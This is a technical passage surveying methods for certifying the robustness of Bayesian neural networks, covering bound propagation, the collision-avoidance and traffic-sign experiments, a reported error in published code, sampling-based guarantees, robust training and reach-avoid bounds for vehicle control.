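Interval propagation is fast, but it does not track when several quantities depend on the same input or weight. Suppose a later layer subtracts $x$ from the output of the one-weight network, giving $wx-x$. For $w$ between 0.85 and 1.15 and $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the true range is −0.165 to 0.165. Interval propagation subtracts the range of $x$ from the range of $wx$, 0.765 to 1.265, and gets −0.335 to 0.365. This range is too wide because the method allows $x$ to take different values in the two terms, such as 0.9 in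 $wx$ and 1.1 in the subtracted $x$. Such errors accumulate over the layers.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of some of these dependencies. Instead of two numbers, it gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the inputs and weights. For a product it uses

$$wz\ \ge\ w^Lz+wz^L-w^Lz^L$$
$$wz\ \le\ w^Uz+wz^L-w^Uz^L$$

In the example, the upper bound on $wx$ is $1.15x+0.9w-1.035$. Subtracting $x$ leaves $0.15x+0.9w-1.035$, which is at most 0.165. The same method gives a lower bound of −0.165, so here the linear method finds the exact range. In general it reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because it also replaces each activation function with straight lines above and below it.

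The linear method takes more computation than the interval method, and its computation grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues tested both on a BNN that advises pilots to climb or descend. They computed lower bounds on the probability that the network recommends climbing throughout a given set of encounters. The interval method gave 0.970 in 117 seconds and the linear method 0.987 in 628 seconds. Later methods improve both the propagation and the choice of boxes. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds the averaged prediction by dynamic programming, and *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness* (2024) reports bounds up to 40% tighter from enlarging the safe regions step by step.

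### Bounding the averaged prediction

For decision robustness, the boxes do not have to be safe. The algorithm takes any non-overlapping boxes $J_i$ and finds the lowest and highest probability that their networks give to class $c$ anywhere in $T$. Let $p_c(x,w)$ be the probability from the network with weights $w$. The averaged probability is then at least

$$D^L_c=\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i}p_c(x,w)$$

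and at most

$$D^U_c=\sum_i P(J_i)\max_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i}p_c(x,w)+\Big(1-\sum_i P(J_i)\Big)$$

The last term covers the weight settings outside all the boxes. Nothing is known about them, so the lower bound uses a class probability of 0 for them and the upper bound uses 1. In practice, looser values from bound propagation replace the exact minima and maxima.

Suppose boxes containing 60% of the posterior give obstacle probabilities between 0.10 and 0.30 throughout $T$, boxes containing another 30% give probabilities between 0.02 and 0.10, and the remaining 10% of the posterior is outside the boxes. The averaged obstacle probability is then between 0.066 and 0.31. The lower bound is above 1/21, so the vehicle provably stops.

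Proving that the vehicle continues on a clear road is harder. The upper bound must be below 1/21, and it includes all the posterior mass outside the boxes. The boxes must therefore hold more than 95.2% of the posterior, however high a probability their networks assign to a clear road.

The paper's main text covers only the case where all errors have equal losses, but an appendix extends the method to unequal losses. If $K_i$ is the loss from wrongly choosing class $i$, then with two classes, a lower bound above $K_i$ divided by the sum of the two losses is enough to certify choosing class $i$. The losses in the braking example give the vehicle's threshold of 1/21.

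These formulas can give a loose lower bound because they take a separate minimum over $T$ for each box. This amounts to letting an attacker choose a different image for each box, although a real attacker has to show all the networks the same one. In the example with ten networks that each miss the obstacle in a different image, every minimum is 0, so the lower bound is 0, even though the true average never falls below 0.81. The bound is loosest when the networks fail on different images, which is also when averaging helps most. An engineer can tighten it by dividing $T$ into smaller parts and bounding each one separately, but the number of parts needed grows quickly with the number of pixels.

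Another difficulty with regression is that the term for the uncovered weights is infinite unless something else limits the network's output. Wicker and colleagues write that the regression bound follows in the same way as the classification bound, with the output in place of a class probability. However, a finite number of bounded boxes always leaves out some of a Gaussian posterior, and a raw output has no limit there.

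### The cost of many weights

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it shrinks rapidly as the network grows. A margin of 2.5 standard deviations covers 98.8% of the probability for one weight. For 100 independent weights, the same margin covers about 29%. This is the best case, in which the box is centred on the mean. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws, and these hold far less on average:

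| Number of weights | Box centred on the mean | Box centred on a random draw (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.03% |
| 1,255 | 0.000015% | about $10^{-42}$% |

Adding more boxes helps only in proportion to their number. Widening them helps much more, but it also widens the output ranges, so the boxes may fail the check.

Samples from HMC avoid this problem. The approximate posterior is then a finite list of weight settings, so the margin can be zero and each "box" is a single network. If the list has 720 equally weighted networks and the computer proves 710 of them safe, the probabilistic robustness is at least 0.986. This bound applies only to those 720 networks, not to weight settings that the HMC chains missed.

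### Collision avoidance across the whole input space

The largest experiment uses a standard problem in which a network advises a pilot how to turn when another aircraft approaches. The network can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, for different parts of the problem. Together the networks were 92% accurate.

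Most robustness tests examine small sets around a few test examples. This one divided the entire input space into about 1.8 million regions, each with one correct advisory, and computed bounds on probabilistic robustness for all of them. A region counted as certified safe if the lower bound was above 0.98 and as certified unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05. The figures below are for networks trained with VI. They are rounded, partly because some of the printed rows do not add up:

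| Correct advisory | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Weak left | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Weak right | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Strong left | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Strong right | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| All regions | 74% | 21% | 6% |

The computation took 61 hours on parallel hardware. It showed that the strong turns, which matter most in an emergency, are the least robust, which the accuracy figure does not reveal. Wicker and colleagues suspect that these advisories had too little training data. That may be part of the reason, but "clear of conflict" has by far the most regions and still has about twice the unsafe share of the weak turns.

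They also subtract 74% from 92% and conclude that roughly 18% of the system's decisions were correct but not robust. This counts the undecided 6% as not robust, although some of those regions may be safe. If all the wrong decisions fall in regions certified unsafe, a more cautious figure is about 13%.

"Unsafe" here also means only that over 95% of the sampled networks give a wrong advisory *somewhere* in the region. They may fail at different points, as in the example with ten images, so the averaged decision could still be right throughout.

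### Reported bounds that the formula does not explain

More seriously, the reported bounds do not fit the stated settings. The experiment used five samples per bound and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. With four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, each network has 1,255 weights and biases. By the Gaussian formula, five such boxes contain less than a millionth of the posterior probability, even if all are centred on the mean. The lower bound on probabilistic robustness cannot exceed the probability of the boxes, so it should be practically zero, but the table lists values above 0.98 for 74% of the regions. The unsafe regions have the same problem, because an upper bound below 0.05 requires unsafe boxes containing more than 95% of the posterior probability.

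The reported bounds on the averaged prediction are also inconsistent with such low coverage. The upper and lower bounds must differ by at least the posterior probability left uncovered, which here is almost 1, but Wicker and colleagues report an average difference of only 0.08 for the VI networks.

The appendix's correction for overlapping boxes cannot explain the figures, because it can only reduce the total. For two boxes, it adds their probabilities and subtracts that of the overlap. The printed algorithm also multiplies the margin by each weight's variance instead of its standard deviation, which would make the boxes even narrower whenever the standard deviation is below 1.

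In the 2020 algorithm, Wicker and colleagues merge overlapping boxes "over each dimension". It is unclear from the description whether this means replacing several boxes with one large box around them all. If it does, the merged box would hold much more probability, but it would also contain weight settings that the propagation never checked, so the bound would not be sound. With five samples and 1,255 weights, even such a merged box would typically hold only about a tenth of the posterior.

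Wider boxes can in principle give high bounds. A single box centred on the mean would hold 98% of the posterior if it extended about 4.3 standard deviations each way. In their 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues write that one sample with "a suitable weight margin" can give a bound of 0.8 for a collision-avoidance network of the same width. A box around a random draw would need a margin of more than five standard deviations to reach that bound. But they give a margin of 2.5 for the 2023 experiment, and do not explain in either version how this produces the reported bounds.

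Other checks suggest that the figures are plausible estimates. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues ran 100 attacks on a BNN for handwritten digits, and all results fell between the computed bounds. In 2020, the average lower bound for a larger digit classifier was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. Such tests could have exposed badly wrong figures, but they cannot replace the missing step in the proof. Until someone supplies that step, the shares of 74% and 21% should count as reported results, not established certificates.

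### Traffic signs

The same doubt applies to the traffic-sign classifier described at the start, for which the reported lower bound on the averaged probability of "speed limit" was 0.81. That network has 471,000 weights, and the experiment used three samples with a margin of three standard deviations. A lower bound of 0.81 requires boxes that hold at least 81% of the posterior, but by the Gaussian formula the boxes in this experiment hold less than $10^{-500}$ of it.

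The experiment also shows how much accuracy a network may have to lose before any certificate is possible. With ordinary training, the classifier reached 98% accuracy on its two classes, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images. They then used a training method from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) that accounts for worst-case changes to the inputs. Accuracy fell to 72%, which they consider too low for use on the road.

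They report certifying this network's predictions as correct on 53.8% of 250 test images for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. They also tried to certify its uncertainty on images that belong to neither class, this time with a confidence threshold of 0.55, and report success for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. The last two groups are too small to give a reliable rate. A network that is only 72% accurate may also be unsure about most images, so the results on noise do not show that it can tell strange signs from familiar ones.

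The 2024 version improves the accuracy but certifies smaller changes. Wicker and colleagues trained a three-class classifier to 96% accuracy and obtained useful guarantees for changes of up to 0.001. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one colour step, compared with two steps in the earlier experiment. An ordinary digital image cannot change by less than one step, so the original would be the only such image in the certified set.

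### Deeper networks and larger images

Wicker and colleagues also ran an easier test on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and the robust training method. On 1,000 test images, the average lower bound on the probability of the correct class stayed above 0.5 for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound above 0.5 for an image guarantees the right decision, because no other class can have a higher probability. The attacks by Feng and colleagues in the previous section changed pixels by up to 0.3, four times as much.

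The digit classifier was also given pictures of clothing. For changes of up to 0.06, the reported bounds guarantee that, on average, an attacker could not push any digit's probability above 0.4. At 0.10, the bounds no longer guarantee anything.

Training affects the bounds more than the width of the network does. In their 2024 tests on digits, Wicker and colleagues used changes of only 0.001 for networks with ordinary training. Those with one hidden layer had lower bounds on probabilistic robustness above 0.7 at every width, but deeper ones did much worse. With robust training, they could allow changes of 0.03, and the bounds began to fall only for wide networks with three layers. The choice of approximate posterior also affected the bounds. One form of VI consistently gave weaker bounds than two others, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to its larger variances. Larger variances widen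 each box, so bound propagation gives looser output ranges.

An experiment on image size used chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, at resolutions from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels. The network had four layers and was trained for robustness. The bounds were computed on the averaged prediction because a diagnosis depends on it. The lower bounds fell sharply as the resolution rose, since every additional pixel adds another uncertain product to the sums. The reported bounds were still non-trivial at 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 inputs.

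They also checked whether the X-ray classifier stays uncertain about pictures of digits and clothing, counting it as uncertain if neither diagnosis had a probability of 0.8 or more. For very small changes, they could certify this for many more digits than clothing pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels, they could not certify uncertainty for any useful share of the images. That size is standard for image classifiers and much smaller than the pictures from a typical driving camera.

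## Tighter bounds, statistical guarantees and training for certifiability

An error in published code explains at least some of the bounds that looked too high. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, reran the 2020 algorithm of Wicker and colleagues and found that the code added and multiplied in the wrong order. It should have multiplied over the weights within each box and then added the results across boxes, but it merged the boxes' ranges for each weight separately and then multiplied over the weights.

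Suppose, for example, that a network has two weights, both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the algorithm has verified one box where both weights lie between −1 and 0 and another where both lie between 0 and 1. Each box holds 0.341 × 0.341 = 0.117 of the posterior, so the correct bound is 0.233. The program would merge the ranges to −1 to 1 for each weight and report 0.683 × 0.683 = 0.466. The extra 0.233 comes from settings with one negative and one positive weight, which the algorithm has not verified. The reported figure is twice the correct bound here, and that ratio doubles with each additional weight, so for 11 weights the figure would be about 1,000 times too high.

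Batten and colleagues asked two other experts to read the code without telling them it had an error, and both found the same error. Batten's team considers the method correct but the values published in 2020 large overestimates. They did not examine the 2023 experiments on collision avoidance and traffic signs. Even if those experiments used the same calculation, the error would not fully explain their results, because the merged boxes discussed earlier would still contain too little of the posterior.

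### Growing the boxes

The older algorithm also uses the same box size for every image, although some images would allow much larger boxes. Batten and colleagues start with a small box around each sampled weight setting, enlarge it in equal steps until bound propagation can no longer prove it safe, and keep the last box that passed.

A second version grows the box unevenly. It computes the gradient of the safety margin with respect to each weight and extends the box further in directions where the margin rises or stays constant. The margin stays constant in many directions because a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU unit does not affect the output while the unit stays inactive.

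In the earlier one-weight example, a network is safe if its weight is at most 1.182, and the weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The first version starts at 1 and extends the box by 0.05 in both directions at each step. The box from 0.85 to 1.15 passes and holds 0.866 of the posterior, but the next box, from 0.80 to 1.20, fails. Lowering the weight increases the safety margin, so the second version could take steps of 0.10 downwards and 0.05 upwards. Its box would reach 0.70 to 1.15 and hold 0.932 of the posterior.

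Batten and colleagues gave each method the same number of bound propagations per image, and tuned the box size of the older method. The table shows the average lower bound on probabilistic robustness for some of their networks:

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Constant boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
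| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, last 3 layers Bayesian | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The abstract reports bounds "up to 40% tighter", but the largest gain in the results is 32.4 percentage points, for the first network. The last row lists an input change of zero. If that is not a misprint, the test covered uncertain weights but no altered images.

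The posteriors in this test were also very narrow. The digit networks with 128 to 1,024 units per layer came from the 2020 study, and their weights have standard deviations of only about 0.00001. For the smallest of them, which has about 100,000 weights, a box around a random draw must extend about seven standard deviations each way to hold most of the posterior. That is still only 0.00007, which is small enough for bound propagation to work. But such a BNN is almost an ordinary network with one set of weights. For the network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%, as one would expect if nearly all the sampled networks behave alike. The network with two layers of 50 units had a wider posterior, with standard deviations of about 0.001, so it is the better test of whether the method works when the weights are uncertain.

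### Averaging one layer at a time

A bound on the averaged prediction does not require boxes of weights. BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, works backwards through the network with dynamic programming, which splits a large problem into a chain of small ones. Let $V_k(z)$ be the average final output, given that layer $k$ has produced the numbers $z$. Leaving out the biases,

$$V_K(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(W_Kz)\big],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1}z))\big]$$

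where $W_k$ holds the random weights that follow layer $k$, and $h$ is the softmax for classification or leaves the output unchanged for regression. The last step gives $V_0(x)$, the averaged prediction for input $x$. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which is true of most VI posteriors.

Each step is manageable because, for a given $z$, a weighted sum of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If the sum has mean $m$ and standard deviation $r$, its average after ReLU is exactly

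$$m\,\Phi(m/r)+r\,\varphi(m/r)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left.

One example is the network $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, where $w_1$ has mean 1, $w_2$ has mean 2, and both have standard deviation 0.5. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the formula gives an average output between 1.81 and 2.21. A method that looks for the worst weights within three standard deviations would have to allow any output from 0 to 9.6.

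In deeper networks, $V_k$ is a complicated curve, so BNN-DP encloses it between two piecewise-linear functions. It divides the possible values of $z$ into a main region, which holds nearly all the probability, and the rest. Outside the main region, the piecewise-linear functions keep growing, but the Gaussian probability falls much faster, so the contribution to the average stays finite. This solves the regression problem from the previous section, where the uncovered weights could make the bound infinite.

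Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a method by Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, which uses Lagrangian duality. The idea is to cut the network between its layers and charge a penalty for any mismatch at the cut. With one hidden layer, any penalty function $\lambda(z)$ gives an upper bound:

$$\max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}[h\mid x]\ \le\ \max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}[\lambda(z)\mid x]+\max_{z}\big(\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]-\lambda(z)\big)$$

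The computer then searches for the penalty that makes the right-hand side smallest. The best choice is $\lambda=V_1$, because the last term is then zero and the bound is exact. Both methods therefore approximate $V_1$, one by recursion and the other by search. In practice, the search covers only simple penalties, such as linear ones, for which the last term could be infinite if the range of $z$ is unlimited.

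To avoid this, the Lagrangian method cuts off each weight's distribution at a chosen number of standard deviations. Berrada and colleagues write that their guarantees hold for the true average, not just for a set of sampled networks. Adams and colleagues object that the bounds are not sound for the full posterior. They calculate that in a network with two layers of only 48 units, a cut-off at three standard deviations retains 0.1% of the posterior. Both claims can be correct, since the average is exact for the truncated distribution, but an engineer would then have to deploy the truncated distribution for the guarantees to apply.

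On data from a simulated robot arm, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the averaged output was as follows (smaller is better):

| Network | Largest input change | BNN-DP | Lagrangian method, cut off at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 units | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 layers of 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP is far tighter, but a gap of 69.5 is also too wide to be useful. On handwritten digits, it certified average changes of 0.015 per pixel for a network with one layer of 64 units and 0.003 with three such layers, while the Lagrangian method reached 0.010 and 0.002. The Lagrangian method did better on convolutional networks, the usual type for images. On CIFAR-10, it certified changes of up to 0.00021, compared with 0.00011 for BNN-DP. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking part of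 the posterior that the Lagrangian method covers. Both CIFAR-10 figures are far smaller than one colour step, so neither has much practical value.

### The bad tail of the posterior

An average can hide a small part of the posterior that behaves badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

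$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]\big]$$

Here $X$ is a loss, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]$ is the value that it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

In the braking example, after three clear roads, networks A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.635, 0.347 and 0.017, and their expected losses for continuing are still 0.40, 1.00 and 12.00. The worst 5% of the posterior consists of all of C and a small part of B.

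| Part of the posterior counted | Loss for continuing | Loss for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Worst half | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Worst 5% | 4.80 | 0.98 |

The Bayes decision is to continue, but an engineer who judges by the worst half or the worst 5% would stop. CVaR replaces the expected loss with a more cautious criterion, but it does not show which choice is right, and someone has to choose and defend the value of $\alpha$.

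Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to pictures of clothing with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. Their score is the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the right class, so it runs from −1 (safe) to 1 (confidently wrong). The average score was −0.191, but it rose to 0.443 over the worst half of outcomes and 0.885 over the worst quarter, each with a margin of 0.1. On handwritten digits, the average was −0.999 even over the worst quarter.

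These scores are statistical estimates. The method draws both the weights and the altered images at random, so even the worst quarter contains only images with random noise, not ones optimised by an attacker. Zhang and colleagues report a range of 0.1 for the digit classifier's average score, compared with 1.572 for BNN-DP, and a shorter computation time. But the BNN-DP range holds for every permitted image, so the two ranges measure different things. The confidence calculation also requires independent outputs, but the paper describes running combinations of sampled inputs and sampled weights, and outputs that share an input or a weight setting are not independent.

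### Sampling networks and stating a confidence

Random sampling can be combined with worst-case inputs if only the weights are random. To estimate probabilistic robustness in this way, an engineer draws $n$ networks from the posterior and runs an ordinary verifier on each one, for all inputs in $T$. A network counts as safe only if the verifier proves it. (Attacking each network instead could miss failures and would make the result too high.) By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of provably safe networks is within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

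$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

If every sampled network passes, far fewer samples are enough. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the posterior is unsafe, the probability that $n$ draws all pass is below $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so $n$ only needs to be large enough to bring this bound below $\delta$.

| Accuracy $\epsilon$ | Confidence $1-\delta$ | Networks needed in general | Networks needed if all pass |
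|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2,649,159 | 4,603 |

Neither formula depends on the number of weights, so a posterior over a million weights needs no more samples than one over ten. The probability of a box, by contrast, shrinks with each added weight. The method works for any posterior that one can sample from. Cardelli and colleagues introduced this approach for BNNs in 2019, treating the robustness of a sampled network as a yes-or-no random variable. In 2020, Michelmore and colleagues developed a statistical framework for end-to-end driving, in which a BNN turns camera images directly into control commands. One sample can be a whole simulated drive, and the same formulas then bound the probability of a crash. The bounds apply only to the kinds of drives that the simulator generates.

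Almost the same method works for the averaged prediction. For each sampled network, the verifier finds a lower bound on the obstacle probability over all images in $T$, and the engineer averages these bounds. If there are 738 networks and their bounds average 0.10, the BNN's averaged probability is at least 0.05 for every image in $T$, with at least 95% confidence. That is above 1/21, so the vehicle stops. If the vehicle uses exactly those 738 networks on the road, the average of their bounds is a guaranteed lower bound, as with a list of HMC samples.

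Adams and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need formal guarantees, which statistical methods do not give. This seems too strict where the only randomness comes from drawing weights. The engineer controls those draws, so their independence is not in doubt, and lowering $\delta$, the chance that the bound is wrong, from 5% to one in a million takes only about four times as many samples. Formal guarantees also depend on correct software, and the error in the 2020 code made published bounds wrong.

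A small chance of error in each certificate matters more when there are many certificates. With $\delta=5\%$ for each of the 1.8 million regions in the collision-avoidance test, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 90,000. At an accuracy of 0.05, keeping the chance of even one false certificate below 5% would require 3,619 networks per region instead of 738. The accuracy is a more serious limit, because if a one-in-a-million share of unsafe networks were unacceptable, about three million networks would all have to pass to give 95% confidence.

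### Training with worst-case inputs

All these methods take the posterior as given. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues, changes the posterior so that there is more to certify. It replaces the usual likelihood of a training example with a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,p_w(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\min_{|x'-x|\le\eta}p_w(y\mid x')$$

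Here $p_w$ is the network's softmax probability and $\eta$ the largest permitted change. The main experiments used $\lambda=0.25$, so the worst altered image had a weight of 0.75. Suppose one network gives the right class a probability of 0.95 on the original image and 0.30 on the worst altered one, while a second gives 0.90 and 0.80. The ordinary likelihood is slightly higher for the first network, but the robust likelihood is 0.46 for the first and 0.83 for the second, so the posterior shifts towards the second.

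Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so training uses a lower bound from interval bound propagation. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images after ordinary training. Training against gradient attacks made the networks resist about 80% of such attacks, but still no images could be certified. Training with interval bounds raised the certified share to as much as 75%. The highest certified shares on other datasets were 73% for clothing images, also at 0.1, and 50% for CIFAR-10 at 1/255. These figures apply to a stored set of sampled networks.

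Feng and colleagues found errors in this paper's attack code, but these do not affect the certified shares because the shares do not depend on any attack.

Training with interval bounds roughly doubled the average certified radius, the largest change for which an image is provably safe, compared with ordinary training. Training against gradient attacks barely changed it. Wicker and colleagues measured the radius with linear bound propagation so that networks trained with interval bounds would not have an advantage.

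They also report better calibrated uncertainty, but they measured whether predictions were less certain on unfamiliar images, not whether stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. Robust training clearly helped digit classifiers shown images of clothing. On CIFAR-10, ordinary BNNs were more confident about house numbers, which they had never seen, than about familiar kinds of images. Robust training reversed this for two of the three approximation methods, but it also made the CIFAR-10 networks less certain about everything, and they were only about 60% accurate.

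Robust training may not improve calibration in the usual sense. The values of the robust likelihood need not add up to one, because each class has its own worst image, although Wicker and colleagues call it a well-defined probability. Suppose the example has two classes and the first network never gives the right one a probability above 0.95. The robust likelihood is then 0.46 for the right class and 0.05 for the other, a total of 0.51. The resulting posterior is useful for finding robust networks, but it no longer follows from Bayes' rule and a model of how the labels arise. Its probabilities need a separate calibration test on ordinary images.

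### Verifiers for fixed weights

Sampling methods can also benefit from the much larger body of research on verifying networks with one set of weights. Tools for this compete mainly in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where they run on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. The competition's standard files describe a network and its permitted inputs and outputs, but not a probability distribution over its weights. Sasaki et al. (2026), in a report on a sister competition for control systems, write that VNN-COMP concentrates on open-loop properties, which concern a network's output for a given input and not how that output affects later inputs.

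A faster verifier for fixed weights speeds up the sampling method, which may call the verifier 738 times for one certificate. It helps less with boxes of weights. Batten and colleagues explain that the exact methods for ordinary networks rely on mixed-integer linear programming, which cannot directly handle the products that arise when the weights of successive layers are all unknown.

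## Certified bounds for a sequence of decisions

A certificate for one decision covers one camera image and small changes to it. A moving vehicle makes hundreds of decisions, and each one affects what the next image shows. To certify a whole manoeuvre, an engineer needs a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls and a bound on how often the manoeuvre ends safely under that model.

Wicker and colleagues compute such bounds for systems whose dynamics are modelled by a BNN. As in the rollouts described earlier, the network predicts each state $x_{k+1}$ from the state $x_k$ and the action that the policy $\pi_k$ chooses in that state, and the model adds Gaussian noise.

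Let $G$ be a goal region and $S$ the safe states outside it. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching $G$ within $N$ steps without entering an unsafe state first:

$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0)=\Pr\big(\exists k\le N:\ x_k\in G\ \text{ and }\ x_j\in S\ \text{ for all } j<k\big)$$

### Working backwards from the goal

Computing this probability forwards would mean passing a whole distribution of states through the network at every step. Working backwards avoids this problem. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At the last step, $V_N$ is 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps it is still 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and for a safe state $x$ it is

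$$V_k(x)=\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p\big(x'\mid x,\pi_k(x),\mathcal{D}\big)\,dx'$$

This is the average value of the next state, weighted by the posterior predictive. Each step back in time needs only one prediction from a known state. $V_0(x_0)$ is the reach-avoid probability.

There are infinitely many states, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute one number $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$. This number is a lower bound on $V_k$ for every state in the cell. The algorithm goes as follows:

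1. Give every goal cell the value 1 and every other cell the value 0.
2. Take a safe cell and draw weight settings from the posterior, each with a small box around it if the posterior is Gaussian.
3. Propagate the whole cell, the policy's action and the weights through the network together. This gives a range that contains every possible next state, which the algorithm then widens to allow for noise.
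4. Find the lowest value among the cells that this range touches.
5. Multiply that value by the posterior probability of the weights, and add up the results without counting overlaps twice.
6. When all the cells are done, go back one time step and repeat.

The result is a sound lower bound because every approximation lowers it. The algorithm counts unchecked weights as contributing 0 to the bound, and when a range touches several cells, it uses the value of the worst one.

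### Three cells and two steps

Suppose a vehicle has two steps to reach a lay-by. An engineer divides the road into three cells, Far, Near and Goal, and everything else is unsafe. For the current policy, bound propagation gives these invented lower bounds on the posterior probability that a network moves the *whole* cell to the cell named:

| From | To Near | To Goal | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
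| Far | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Near | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With no steps left, only Goal has a value above 0. With one step left, Near is worth 0.90 and Far 0.20. With two steps left, the value of Far is

$$0.20\times1+0.70\times0.90=0.83$$

and the value of Near is $0.90\times1+0.05\times0.90=0.945$. A vehicle that starts anywhere in Far therefore reaches the lay-by safely with probability at least 0.83, according to the model.

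The published algorithm uses a coarser sum. It picks a threshold, counts only the networks that move the whole cell to cells with at least that value, and treats each of those cells as having exactly the threshold value. With a threshold of 0.90, the bound for Far is $0.90\times0.90=0.81$. With a threshold of 1, it counts only the networks that move the whole cell straight to Goal, and the bound falls to 0.20. Both bounds are sound, but 0.20 is too loose to be useful. Wicker and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value among the neighbouring cells and report that this works well in practice.

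### Choosing the safest action

The same recursion can choose actions. At each step and in each cell, the computer tries every available action and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. Suppose the vehicle in Far can also accelerate, which takes the whole cell to Goal with probability at least 0.50 and to Near with probability at least 0.20.

With one step left, accelerating is better because its bound is 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the original action. With two steps left, the original action is better because its bound is 0.83, compared with $0.50+0.20\times0.90=0.68$ for accelerating. The best policy therefore depends on the time left as well as on the state.

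Such a policy maximises the bound, but it may not maximise the true probability. If two actions are equally safe, the algorithm chooses the one that produces tighter ranges. The printed formula for choosing actions also appears to contain a misprint. It assigns each group of next cells the value at the top of the group's range, whereas the formula for certifying a policy uses the bottom, as a lower bound requires.

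When there are too many actions to test each one in a reasonable time, Wicker and colleagues train one small neural network per time step to choose the actions, then certify the resulting policy.

### The navigation experiments

Their main tests use a simulated puck that slides across a plane. The puck has a two-dimensional position and velocity, and the policy applies a force in each direction. The V1 layout has one obstacle between the start and the goal. V2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaved triangular obstacles.

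The researchers first learned the dynamics and a policy together, by repeatedly running the policy, adding the new data and refitting the BNN. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and they sampled its weights with HMC. The reward for this "learned" policy was the distance moved towards the goal, minus a penalty for being close to obstacles. They then used the recursion to choose the best of 100 possible forces for each cell and time step, which gave the "synthesised" policy.

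| Layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| V1 | Synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| V2 | Learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| V2 | Synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The average bound rose three- to fourfold on every layout. The policies also succeeded more often in simulation. Wicker and colleagues explain that the reward only discouraged passing through obstacles, while the reach-avoid specification rules it out.

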